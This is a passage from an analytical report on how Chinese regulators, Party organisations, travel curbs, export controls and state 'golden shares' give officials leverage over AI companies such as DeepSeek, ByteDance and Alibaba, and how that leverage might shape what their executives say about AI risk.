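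Large models could be restricted too, and here the draft reaches the companies that matter most. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays three tests from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

- training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer
- the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training
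- its capabilities rank in the world's top ten

Chan notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. The third test leaves officials more room for judgement, since the top ten differs between benchmarks and a model's rank can change every few weeks. A developer signing a contract might not know whether its model will count as restricted on the day of delivery.

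Companies seem to have influenced the result. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed some of the AI controls after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is close to the state and has an interest in presenting the process as reasonable. But the change between the limits discussed in July and the October draft fits the lawyers' account, and it resembles the softening of the Interim Measures in 2023.

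### Selling access and transferring a model

Under the draft, a company exports restricted technology only if the technology physically leaves mainland China. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a restricted Alibaba model. If the bank uses the model over the internet while it runs on Alibaba's servers in China, Alibaba has exported nothing. If Alibaba installs the model on the bank's own computers, it has exported the technology and needs a licence. If Alibaba runs the model on its own cloud servers in Indonesia, that is also an export, but Alibaba may be able to get an automatic licence because it keeps control of the machines.

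The Commerce Ministry explained these distinctions in answers to reporters, which Phoenix News (2026) published in full. Apps, websites and small versions of a model that run on a customer's device also count as access. The controls do not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. A new open release qualifies for an automatic licence, which the ministry says companies would receive almost as soon as they report the export.

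The ordinary licence is slower and gives officials more control. Under China's standing regulations on technology trade, a company that wants to export a restricted technology must first ask for permission to negotiate. The ministries have 30 working days to decide, and the company may not hold substantive talks with the customer until they approve. After the two sides sign a contract, officials have another 15 working days to check it. Few foreign customers would want to wait up to six weeks for substantive talks when an American supplier could start immediately.

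Most of the money from foreign users probably comes through online access, which the draft leaves alone. The draft matters more for companies that install models for large foreign clients or license them to other developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) similarly says that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers.

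The ministry gave AI risk as one of its reasons. Its spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI under human control, and spoke of working with other countries against the risk that AI spreads or escapes control. But the draft also gives founders a commercial reason to be careful about specifics, because a founder who says the company's own model can break into computer systems is describing the kind of technology the ministry wants to restrict or ban.

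### A registration that already applies

Since 16 October, without waiting for the final catalogue, the Commerce Ministry has required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first on its website, even if the export had already begun. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notifying the company.

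On paper, registration is a duty to inform. Companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. On the form, they give the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. The announcement describes no procedure for refusing a registration and sets no deadline for processing one.

The state-linked outlet Yuyuan Tantian described it differently, writing on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Notifying an office of its plans does not normally give a company rights. The wording could be loose, or officials could be treating registration as approval, as they came to do with model filings. Neither company had confirmed the news when Reuters asked.

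It is also unclear what DeepSeek gained from the registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The exemption for public technology should cover the models DeepSeek had already released, so the registration presumably concerns new models or private licensing deals.

The speed is more informative. If the account is accurate, both companies finished within six days of the announcement, DeepSeek a month after reports that the CAC was investigating it. Either the CAC had quietly closed its investigation or the Commerce Ministry did not consider it an obstacle. An investigation by one regulator apparently does not hold up all the other permissions a company needs.

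Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the ministries could finish before 2027 and publish guidance afterwards. The official notice gives no date. By early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue, and the temporary registration lasts until one takes effect.

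### Selling shares outside the mainland

China's securities rules treat Hong Kong as overseas. Since 31 March 2023, a mainland company that applies to list there has had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission within three working days of its application. The requirement also covers listings through an offshore parent company if most of the business is in the mainland.

The commission has 20 working days to complete a filing once the documents are in order, but this doesn't include time the company spends answering questions or the commission spends consulting other ministries. Officials can therefore take many months without missing the deadline. They can also block a listing if the competent authorities find that it may endanger national security. For an AI company, the CAC or the Commerce Ministry might well have a view on that risk.

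Zhipu and MiniMax both needed this filing for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, and Moonshot needs it for its own. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu listed before the rules existed. They must report new share sales on the same exchange, but only after completing them, so officials have much less to withhold. ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek would need the filing only if they decided to list outside the mainland.

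Moonshot's experience suggests that officials can ask for more than the rules require. The 2023 rules allow offshore holding companies, and MiniMax listed with a Cayman Islands parent. Later in the year of that listing, Moonshot reportedly had to dismantle its offshore structure to win approval. The written rules had not obviously changed, so officials probably now want something different from AI companies.

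Before listing in New York, a company must also apply for a cybersecurity review by the CAC if it holds personal information on more than a million users, as the owner of any popular chatbot does. That rule followed the DiDi affair and does not automatically apply to listings in Hong Kong.

### Permission to travel

The evidence on travel is weaker because it consists of press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. A March 2025 Wall Street Journal report is the most useful for the question of speech, since it gives reasons and examples. Officials reportedly feared that AI leaders might reveal confidential information abroad, or that the United States might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The newspaper also said that another founder had cancelled a US trip on instructions from Beijing, and that Liang Wenfeng had turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris,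 though it did not attribute his decision to an instruction.

The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. The Straits Times later carried a report that China had expanded travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms. By September 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that the rules also covered some executives' families.

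These restrictions could lead executives to say less about AI dangers even if no official cares about the subject. International summits are among the few places where someone is likely to ask a Chinese founder about extinction or loss of control in front of foreign reporters, so a founder who stays in Hangzhou for fear of being detained in Paris is less likely to be asked.

### The permissions compared

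Officials have the most freedom to delay where they face no deadline or can pause the time limit. The table leaves out the CAC's power to suspend a service, since a company can't apply in advance for protection from it.

| Permission | Who grants it | When it is needed | Deadline for officials | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model filing | CAC and its provincial offices | Before a public launch in the mainland | None published | Competitors release better models first |
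| Technology export registration | Commerce Ministry | Since 16 October 2026, before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad | None in the announcement | Foreign licensing deals have to wait |
| Technology export licence | Commerce Ministry, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | For restricted AI technologies, once the new catalogue takes effect | 30 working days, then 15 more for the contract; automatic licences are much faster | The customer may choose a foreign supplier |
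| Overseas listing filing | China Securities Regulatory Commission | When applying to list in Hong Kong or abroad | 20 working days, excluding questions and consultation | The company may run short of cash or miss a strong market |
| Cybersecurity review | CAC | Before listing abroad with data on more than a million users; not automatic for Hong Kong | Yes, but officials can extend it | The share sale stops, and the company may lose new users as DiDi did |
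| Foreign travel | Unclear; officials or the employer, according to press reports | Before a trip, for some executives, staff and relatives | None published | Missed meetings with investors, customers and researchers |

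## Communist Party organisations inside AI companies

The officials who grant these permissions all work outside the company, but the Communist Party also has organisations inside many private companies, made up of employees who are Party members. Unlike its counterpart in a state-owned company, a Party organisation in a private company has no right to discuss major decisions before the board makes them. The national rules on Party organisations also don't require it to approve the chief executive's public statements. It could still affect what executives say, because it answers to Party officials outside the company, and those officials are supposed to consult it before giving the company's head a political post.

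### When a company must have one

Article 30 of the Party constitution requires any enterprise with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation (China Daily 2023, in English). The Party has about 100 million members, roughly 7% of China's population, so a start-up with 200 employees could expect to have about 14, well above the threshold.

A company of that size would form a branch, which organises study sessions and supervises its members directly. Under the Party's 2018 regulations on branches, a branch normally has no more than 50 members. A company with many more can have a Party committee with several branches under it, so having a committee mostly shows that a company employs a lot of Party members. In a private company, the Party constitution gives a committee the same role as a branch.

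Article 18 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) backs up the Party's rule by requiring companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party activities. The law doesn't define these conditions, though a room and time for meetings would be obvious examples. It covers only companies established in China, so it applies to MiniMax's mainland subsidiaries but not to their Cayman Islands parent.

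Some companies appear to have met the threshold without setting up a Party organisation. Local guidance from 2018, published by the justice bureau of Yinchuan in north-western China, told senior officials to intervene personally when a fairly large private company met the conditions for a Party organisation but didn't have one.

### Private and state-owned companies

The CCP Central Committee's *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, issued in December 2019, require Party committees to discuss important business matters before the board or managers decide them. The same person generally serves as Party secretary and company chair, and Party committee members who sit on the board must carry out the committee's decisions there.

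| | Private company | State-controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed for a Party organisation | 3 | 3 |
| Members needed for a committee | No fixed number in the constitution; the Party organisation above must approve | 100, or fewer with approval from above |
| Main role | Carry out Party policy, oversee compliance with the law and lead the trade union | Lead the company and discuss major matters before the board does |
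| Secretary's position in the company | Not specified in the constitution | Usually the chair |
| Mention in the company's articles | Not required by the Company Law | Required |

The Company Law gives Party organisations a "leading role" only in companies that the state wholly owns or controls. A small state stake doesn't put a private company in this category, so China Mobile's share of DeepSeek, which is probably a little over 1%, doesn't give a Party branch there the right to discuss Liang Wenfeng's plans before he acts on them.

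A Party organisation in a private company can influence major decisions indirectly through the trade union, which the Party constitution places under its leadership. The company must ask the union for its opinion before a restructuring or other major change, but doesn't have to follow it. Huawei is a harder case because employees hold nearly all of the company through a union body, so on paper the Party organisation leads the main shareholder. Huawei says the union is only a legal vehicle for the employees' shares.

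The Party leadership seemed to want more influence over private business in September 2020, when it issued an opinion on "united front work" in the private economy, which means cultivating business people and keeping them politically close to the Party. It called for private companies to explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics", according to Scott Livingston's translation in CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector*. Livingston pointed out that Xi had used similar words about state-owned companies in 2016, around the time that hundreds of them wrote a role for the Party into their charters. He also cited a speech by Ye Qing, a vice-chair of the official federation of private business, who wanted a company's Party group to control personnel decisions and carry out audits. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP’s New Directives for United Front Work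 in Private Enterprises* concluded that Party bodies would supervise private companies more closely and directly.

The laws that followed were milder than those readings suggested. The revised Company Law limits the Party's leading role to state-controlled companies. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, says Party organisations in private companies provide "political guidance", and only encourages companies with suitable conditions to adopt the "Chinese characteristics" system. Neither law contains Ye's proposals. Livingston's concern was reasonable in 2020, but six years later the Party still has no general legal right to choose a private company's managers.

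### Which AI companies have one

Among the large, older companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei all have Party committees, according to the companies themselves or Chinese state media. It is much harder to learn what these committees do. When the US House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei in 2012, the company acknowledged that it had a Party committee and said Chinese law required one, but would not explain which decisions that committee reviewed.

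Much less is public about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Each is large enough that it very probably has at least three Party members, which would require it to form a branch. But this is an inference from headcount, and the Yinchuan guidance suggests that companies do not always form a branch when required.

DeepSeek's better-documented ties to the state don't show whether it has a Party branch, since a company could have these ties without one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* notes that in 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty organisations that led the drafting of a plan for national data security standards, and that Liang attended a State Council experts' forum in January 2025. These ties also probably gave Liang more contact with senior officials than a branch secretary would have.

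### What the organisation does

Members elect a secretary, but the Party organisation above must approve the result and can replace the secretary between elections if it thinks this necessary. Under the Yinchuan guidance, a Party committee for the industry handles day-to-day supervision and meets at least once a quarter to discuss problems with Party work in companies. A separate work committee sets an annual plan and assesses the results. The company's own Party organisation must promptly pass on and carry out decisions and instructions from above.

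If AI companies in Beijing or Hangzhou come under a similar arrangement, officials there could ask a company's Party secretary to pass a message to its founder, without a summons or published notice. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out, so such messages are hard to rule out, but this isn't evidence that anyone has sent one about AI risk.

The Party constitution and the Company Law don't give the secretary of a private company's Party organisation a seat on the board or at management meetings, but the secretary may attend because he or she also holds another job at the company. Zhang Fuping, ByteDance's Party secretary during a 2018 dispute with regulators, was also a vice-president and editor-in-chief. An executive with both roles might read sensitive public statements before release as part of his ordinary work. If he cut a sentence about human extinction from a founder's speech, even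 his colleagues might not know whether he had acted as Party secretary or as a manager worried about press coverage.

The Party constitution's rules on speaking in public are narrow. Article 17 requires members to get a Party organisation's approval before expressing a new view on a major issue on its behalf, which doesn't cover a chief executive speaking for the company. Article 16 requires a lower Party organisation that disagrees with a decision from above to carry it out without voicing its disagreement publicly. That could bind Baidu's Party committee, but the article doesn't mention company management.

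Executives who are Party members face a further risk, because the Party can discipline members who publicly attack the central leadership's major policies, with penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion. They could probably repeat the CAC's warning about loss of control safely, but might be disciplined for calling the national push to spread AI through the economy reckless. Outsiders often can't tell which founders are Party members. Jack Ma's membership became widely known only in 2018, when the *People's Daily* identified him as a member, nearly twenty years after he founded Alibaba.

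The expectations are vaguer for founders outside the Party. The 2020 opinion says officials should guide business people to "strictly regulate their own words and actions" and to be modest and low-key. It also calls for closer management of forums and salons held by entrepreneurs' organisations, where a founder might speculate freely about the future. That clause doesn't obviously cover academic conferences.

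The Private Economy Promotion Law made part of this a legal duty. Private companies and the people who run them must support the Party's leadership, and they must protect the country's image when they invest or do business abroad. Shanghai, where MiniMax is based, repeats the first duty in its own regulations (Shanghai Municipality, 2026). The national law attaches no specific penalty to either duty, and it also protects private companies' right to run their own business. A cautious lawyer might still advise a founder travelling to a foreign summit not to say that Chinese AI companies neglect safety, because someone could read this as damaging the country's image.

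### Control, ceremony or access to officials

People who see Party organisations as instruments of control can point to the chain of command and the duty to carry out instructions from above. Sceptics say that most of these bodies in private companies hold study sessions and volunteer days, and that managers tolerate them because they cost little. Companies may instead want them because a good relationship with the local Party committee helps with loans, permits and disputes.

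Gong and Wang (2020) tried to measure how Party-building affects the vitality of private companies, using the 2012 survey of private enterprises in China. On average, the operating rate (roughly the share of capacity in use) was 3.2% higher in companies with a Party organisation than in those without one. If this is a relative difference, a factory that would otherwise have run at 70% of capacity would have run at about 72%. Owners' intention to seize opportunities and grow quickly was also 4.5% higher in companies with a Party organisation.

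Successful companies may simply be more likely to have a Party organisation, because they employ more people and attract more attention from officials. Gong and Wang tried to correct for this by matching companies with similar characteristics and by using an instrumental variable, which is an outside factor that affects whether a company has a Party organisation but should not otherwise affect its performance. The results held up. However, such corrections depend on the variables available, and a local government's favour is hard to measure.

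The result fits the idea that Party organisations help companies get access to officials, but they could also be controlling the companies. Local officials want factories to stay open and keep people employed, so a Party organisation that pressed managers to do this could also raise the operating rate. The survey also predates Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, none of which existed in 2012, and a study of how much capacity companies use is weak evidence about what founders will say in public.

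In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen Party-building, teach employees socialist core values and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a Party organisation, but it hadn't prevented the closure. The apology looks more like an attempt to placate officials than the result of a Party committee directing Zhang, although he may have had help with the wording.

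Better evidence would come from cases where the Party's wishes and the company's interests conflict. An organisation that mainly provides access should bring loans and permits but rarely stop managers from doing something profitable. If it exercises control, the secretary should have blocked some decisions that managers wanted. Former employees could describe such cases, and internal records could show whether the secretary has to approve speeches or press releases.

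The timing of a Party branch's creation could also help show whether it restrains a founder. If two similar AI start-ups have talkative founders and only one sets up a branch, a restraining effect should make that founder more guarded about AI risk in the following months, while the other carries on as before. The comparison would need care, because a start-up big enough for a branch may also be preparing to sell shares, and its lawyers would then also be advising the founder to be guarded.

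### Seats in the legislature and the advisory body

Some business leaders have a more personal tie to the Party-state as members of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the government. Neither body often opposes the leadership, but members can submit proposals and meet senior officials, and the press covers what they say at the annual sessions in March.

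The 2020 opinion calls for strict political vetting of business people proposed for such posts, and for officials to ask the company's Party organisation for its view of them. This is the clearest influence that a Party organisation has over the head of a private company. The opinion also calls for performance evaluations and "exit mechanisms", so officials can take a seat away as well as give one.

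A seat in the national legislature can make a company more profitable. In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), the political scientist Rory Truex compared companies whose chief executives held seats between 2008 and 2012 with other Chinese companies, weighted so that the two groups had similar finances beforehand. He estimated that a seat added 1.5 percentage points to a company's annual returns and three to four points to its operating profit margin. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the reputation that came with the seat rather than from influence over policy. An executive who embarrassed the leadership could lose both the seat and that reputation.

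Baidu's Robin Li sat in the CPPCC from 2013 to 2023. Membership gave him an officially approved place to raise the harms of AI, and in March 2019 he submitted a proposal on strengthening research into AI ethics. A call for research is a mild thing to say about a dangerous technology, though, and members usually frame proposals as constructive advice to the government.

Li wasn't on the list of members for the term that began in 2023. Officials gave no public reason, but Tencent's Pony Ma left the national legislature at the same time, so the change probably had little to do with what Li had said about AI. Comparing his remarks before and after 2023 wouldn't reliably show whether the seat had made him more careful, because ChatGPT had appeared only a few months earlier and journalists were starting to ask technology executives harder questions about AI.

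## Special management shares and other state shareholdings

A special management share, usually called a golden share in English-language reporting, is a stake of about 1% that a state body buys in a company or, more often, in one of its subsidiaries. It gives the state body rights that such a small stake wouldn't normally carry, such as a board seat for an official or a veto over content.

Nearly all the known special management shares are in companies that run news or video platforms. None are known at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, which limits how much of their founders' behaviour these shares could explain.

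### From state media to private platforms

The Party's Central Committee included special management shares in a reform programme in November 2013. According to *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei 2023), the aim was to let the state sell its majority stakes in media and other firms without completely losing control of them. Officials soon began using the shares for the opposite purpose, having private companies sell a small stake to the state.

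The *Online Publishing Service Management Rules* of February 2016, translated by DigiChina, provide for special management shares in one line and leave the details to the media regulator. In May the regulator urged the big video platforms, including Youku and Tencent's service, to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to state media groups. Global Voices reported that the platforms had until 10 June to sign initial agreements and until July to complete the contracts. The state shareholder would screen programmes in advance and have a say in investments, partnerships and the choice of senior managers. The plan seems to have stalled, at least at Youku, where the first known stake of this kind dates from September 2022.

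The CAC gave the system a firmer legal basis in its May 2017 rules for online news. Under Article 6, in DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), news services that meet certain conditions "shall be subject to a special management share system". The article doesn't list the conditions and leaves the detailed rules for the CAC to write separately. Han Kun Law Offices' *Internet News Information Service Industry Reshuffle?* (2017) pointed out that it wasn't clear whether the system covered platforms or only news publishers, whether there was a minimum stake, or whether the state would get a board seat or a veto.

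The CAC does not appear to have published those detailed rules. The closest thing to a template is the media regulator's 2016 advice to state groups to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. Companies have presumably had to negotiate the rest individually.

Also in 2017, the CAC and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund, which has bought most of the best-known stakes. The CAC therefore helped to create the fund that buys the share, and it also decides whether a private platform gets a news licence, which lasts only three years.

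A company that only develops AI models has no obvious need for this licence. The 2017 rules define news as reports and comment on public affairs, such as politics, the economy and the military, and on sudden incidents. Han Kun Law Offices read this as excluding ordinary science and technology news. The rules also require a security assessment when a news service adds a function that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Nearly the same phrase is now used to determine which AI models need a filing. When the CAC regulated chatbots in the Interim Measures, it kept the phrase and the security assessment but left out the shareholding.

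### How Weibo's 1% works

Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the clearest first-hand account of a special management share. Weibo runs a social network with 567 million monthly users. The listed company is based in the Cayman Islands, and because China restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, it operates through mainland companies that it controls by contract. The most relevant of these is Beijing Weimeng Technology, which holds Weibo's main licences and domain names.

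Four employees of Weibo or its parent company own 99% of Weimeng on paper. They have signed their votes over to Weibo, pledged their shares to it as security and given it an option to buy them out.

The state has the other 1%. In April 2020 WangTouTongDa, a company that belongs to the CAC's fund, paid 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for it. WangTouTongDa can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors, and it can veto certain decisions about content and certain future fundraising.

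The other two directors can outvote the state's one, so most of the state's power comes from the veto. The state's stake in Weimeng also matters because the group needs Weimeng's licences to run its network legally. The companies that Weibo controls by contract brought in 86% of its revenue in 2025. WangTouTongDa did not sign the contracts that bind the employees, so Weibo cannot vote the 1% stake or force its sale, and the state can keep the arrangement for as long as it wants.

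But these rights apply at Weimeng. They do not give the state a seat on the board of the listed company, which Weibo's chief executive reports to.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

The state has broader rights at ByteDance. The Financial Times saw the charter and bylaws of the company's main Chinese unit, Beijing ByteDance Technology, and The Irish Times carried the newspaper's report in January 2023. In April 2021, the CAC's fund and two other state groups used a joint company to buy 1% of the unit for 2 million yuan. They nominated Wu Shugang as one of the unit's three directors. Wu had spent several years running the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

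The bylaws give Wu most of his power over content. The unit needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is responsible for censorship on apps such as Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The wording quoted in the article only lets Wu refuse a candidate, though the article also describes this as a right to appoint the editor. Wu can also chair a "content safety committee" or choose who does, and the board must meet whenever he proposes it.

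His power over business matters is mostly a vote on strategy, investment plans, mergers, profit distribution, and the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these issues. Wei reported that by March 2023 the CAC's director at the unit was an official from the bureau that oversees data security and algorithms.

The state took 1% stakes in two Alibaba units. State-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought into a Youku unit in September 2022 and put one of its own managers on the board, according to Inquirer Business' *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units* (2023). The CAC's fund then bought into Guangzhou Lujiao, in a deal that Reuters dated to December and the Financial Times to 4 January 2023. Guangzhou Lujiao's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. People involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted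 tighter control over content at Youku and at UCWeb, a web browser. The stakes cover a small part of Alibaba's business. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* puts its entertainment and culture arm at about 4% of group revenue.

For much of 2023, the press reported that Tencent was about to issue such a share. In January, people briefed on the talks said that Tencent was pushing for an investor from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. But Ye found in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show* that Wangtou Zhicheng, a company belonging to the CAC's fund, took 1% of Shenzhen Yayue Technology on 18 October 2023. Until then, another Tencent subsidiary had owned all of Shenzhen Yayue.

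*China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by Sayari, a company that analyses corporate records, adds that Wangtou Zhicheng had existed since July 2022. Wangtou Zhicheng's officers also appear at the companies that hold the CAC fund's other golden shares. The records therefore establish who owns the stake but not what rights came with it. Tencent declined to comment.

| Company | Unit that sold 1% | State holder | Date | Price | Rights made public |
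|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | CAC's fund | April 2020 | 10.7 million yuan | One of three directors; veto over some content and fundraising decisions |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | CAC's fund and two other state groups | April 2021 | 2 million yuan | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; control of the content safety committee; votes on business matters |
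| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television | Zhejiang Media Group | September 2022 | Not reported | A director |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | CAC's fund | December 2022 or January 2023 | Not reported | A new director, probably from the CAC |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | CAC's fund | October 2023 | 600,000 yuan | None |

The prices are too low for these to be ordinary investments, and the state didn't make these deals for the dividends. It paid 2 million yuan for 1% of the unit that holds the licence for Douyin, which would value the whole unit at 200 million yuan, or about $30 million. The same calculation for Tencent's unit gives about $8 million.

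The state's rights at Alibaba and Tencent may not match those at ByteDance. In 2022 a Beijing state broadcaster took 1% of the main unit of Kuaishou, Douyin's largest rival, and the unit appointed a director who shares the name of a former executive at one of the broadcaster's subsidiaries. This arrangement looks like the others from the outside, but Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites.

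### Ordinary state investments

The CAC's fund also makes investments that seem to carry no special rights. In *China's golden tech grab* (Oman Observer, 2022), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang counted more than 40 technology companies in the fund's portfolio, including the AI company SenseTime. She wrote that most of these investments did not look like golden shares, and could name only Weibo and ByteDance as companies where the fund or its affiliates had taken a board seat.

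So the shareholder's name doesn't show which kind of stake it holds, and company registers don't mark golden shares. Sayari suggests looking for clues: a holding of about 1%, a state owner further up the ownership chain, and a new director with a background in government or state media.

China Mobile's small stake in DeepSeek would match two of those clues. But China Mobile bought it in an ordinary funding round, and there are no reports that it has a director or a veto. On present evidence, the stake is a plain investment, as are the stakes local government funds took in Zhipu before it listed.

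Investments like these are common in China, so a state shareholder doesn't make an AI start-up unusual. Wei cites an estimate by Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, that companies in which the government owned 20% to 80% made up about 26% of the mainland stock market's value in 2023.

Ordinary shareholders can still have influence, especially over a company that will soon need more money. A city fund that disliked a founder's interviews could stay out of the next funding round. A private fund could do the same, so little of a city fund's influence depends on its belonging to the state. City funds also tend to care about jobs, tax revenue and where the company puts its headquarters.

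### The missing model developers

Besides the companies in the table, the reported cases include Kuaishou and the truck-hailing company Full Truck Alliance. Egypt Independent adds 36Kr, a technology news site, and Qutoutiao, a news app. None of this reporting documents a special management share at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the reporting dates from between 2021 and early 2024, when journalists were looking at platforms and had little reason to check the registers of young AI laboratories. Deals can also take a long time to become public. Ye notes that ByteDance agreed to its golden share in late 2019 and that the stake appeared in the register only a year and a half later. If DeepSeek had agreed to a golden share in the summer of 2026, outsiders might not know yet.

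Zhipu and MiniMax would be the easiest to check, because both had to publish detailed prospectuses before they listed in January 2026. Investors expect to read about a shareholder with a veto, as Weibo's annual report shows. A careful reading of the two prospectuses would settle the question better than press reports.

There are also good reasons to expect no such share. The written rule applies to news services, and these companies mainly sell access to models. The CAC has less need for a stake in them. A director inside the company is useful at a social network, where millions of new posts appear each day, but the CAC can test a chatbot before launch and send it back until its answers are acceptable. This could change if chatbots become the main way people in China follow the news, because officials might then require a news licence for them too.

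ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent develop AI models as well as run platforms, so this form of state leverage exists inside three of the nine companies relevant here. It is unclear whether it extends to their AI work. The ByteDance bylaws that became public concern its media platforms and predate the launch of its chatbot, Doubao. The reports on Alibaba and Tencent do not connect the stakes with AI models.

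### Control, protection or the price of a licence

Many observers see these shares simply as a way to control content. The choices of companies and directors support this view. The state sent ByteDance a director who was an expert in online commentary, an unlikely choice if it wanted commercial influence over the company.

The state seems to have taken some of these shares for reasons other than controlling content. Full Truck Alliance, which matches lorries with loads, has little content to censor but a lot of data about roads and freight. In ByteDance's case, people involved in policy discussions told Wei that China's leadership also wanted a say in what happened to TikTok's algorithm, after the first Trump administration had tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business. By 2026 the state had other ways to keep AI technology in China. It ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus,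 and no one has reported that the state owned a share in either company.

On another reading, the company gets protection in return. An official on the board can object early and in private, which is less damaging for everyone than a public investigation. In Zhang's example, a state director might have vetoed DiDi's New York listing, and the company would have escaped the investigation that followed. But DiDi would then have been safe only because it had done what the regulator wanted, and that kind of protection is hard to distinguish from control.

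State shareholdings have offered companies poor protection from regulators. The CAC fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, although the CAC's fund had held a stake in the company since the previous year. The fines totaled just over $2 million, or about $45,000 each, which Weibo could easily afford. In December the CAC summoned and reprimanded Weibo's executives and fined the company again, and its shares fell by almost 10% in a day. Full Truck Alliance was not protected either. The CAC opened a surprise cybersecurity review of the company in July 2021, two weeks after it listed in New York.

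Zhang gives two explanations for this. First, a director can veto only what comes before the board, and most regulation concerns daily operations that never reach it, such as how a company treats its workers or handles users' data. Second, the stake belongs to one part of the state, so having the CAC's fund as a shareholder does little to protect a company from the competition authority.

The investigation of September 2026 provides a little more evidence on whether state shareholdings protect companies. The CAC reportedly summoned SenseTime along with other laboratories, so the fund's past investment did not exempt it. The CAC then concentrated on two companies with no known golden share, but the detailed examples in Anthropic's report are a simpler explanation for that choice than the idea that golden shares protected other companies.

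ByteDance told Wei that its unit had to adopt the golden-share arrangement to get licences for its apps. Unnamed sources similarly told Reuters that golden shares helped companies get permission to distribute news and video. Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarises an essay in which the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that platforms gave up some decision-making power because they needed a supply of news, which state-controlled media produce.

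This explanation fits the written rule best. It also explains why Weibo kept getting fined, since a licence doesn't exempt a company from the other rules. If the share is mainly a condition of getting a news licence, a company that doesn't need the licence has little reason to sell one, and the state has no routine occasion to ask for it.

### Could these rights reach a chief executive's speech?

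The rights that have become public cover content on the company's platforms, the choice of editor, fundraising and other board business. They do not mention what executives say in interviews or at conferences, so on the face of it a chief executive would not need anyone's consent to tell a conference that AI might escape human control.

The state director's vote on executives at ByteDance comes closest to a way of punishing an executive for a speech. The Financial Times says the vote covers the group's top three executives, who would presumably include the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Wei describes it as a vote on the subsidiary's personnel, and ByteDance says the subsidiary has no say in the group's global operations. Wei's version seems more likely, because the charter belongs to the subsidiary. Even if the Financial Times is right, a state director who wanted to punish Liang would have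 only one of three votes and might need to persuade another director.

Control over platforms gives officials a more practical way to restrict speech, whoever employs the speaker. If Moonshot's founder posted a warning about human extinction on Weibo, the state's veto over content there could conceivably cover it, even if the state owned no part of Moonshot. But the CAC would have little need for the veto, because under the 2017 rules platforms must already delete prohibited content and officials can summon their managers.

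Informal influence is harder to rule out. ByteDance's unit has to hold a board meeting at least every quarter, and after a few years its managers must have a good idea of what the official on its board dislikes. They could pass this on to the group's leaders. A Party secretary inside the company or the staff who deal with the CAC over filings could also tell the leaders what officials dislike, so it would be difficult to show that the share caused any particular silence.

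If special management shares restrain executives, the leaders of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent should be more guarded about AI dangers than the founders of start-ups with no known golden share. If dependence on approvals matters more, the start-up founders should be more guarded. Even if the leaders of the three large companies were clearly more guarded, it would be hard to attribute this to the shares, because large listed companies everywhere employ staff to keep their chief executives from making alarming statements.

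## How dependence on approvals could change what an executive says

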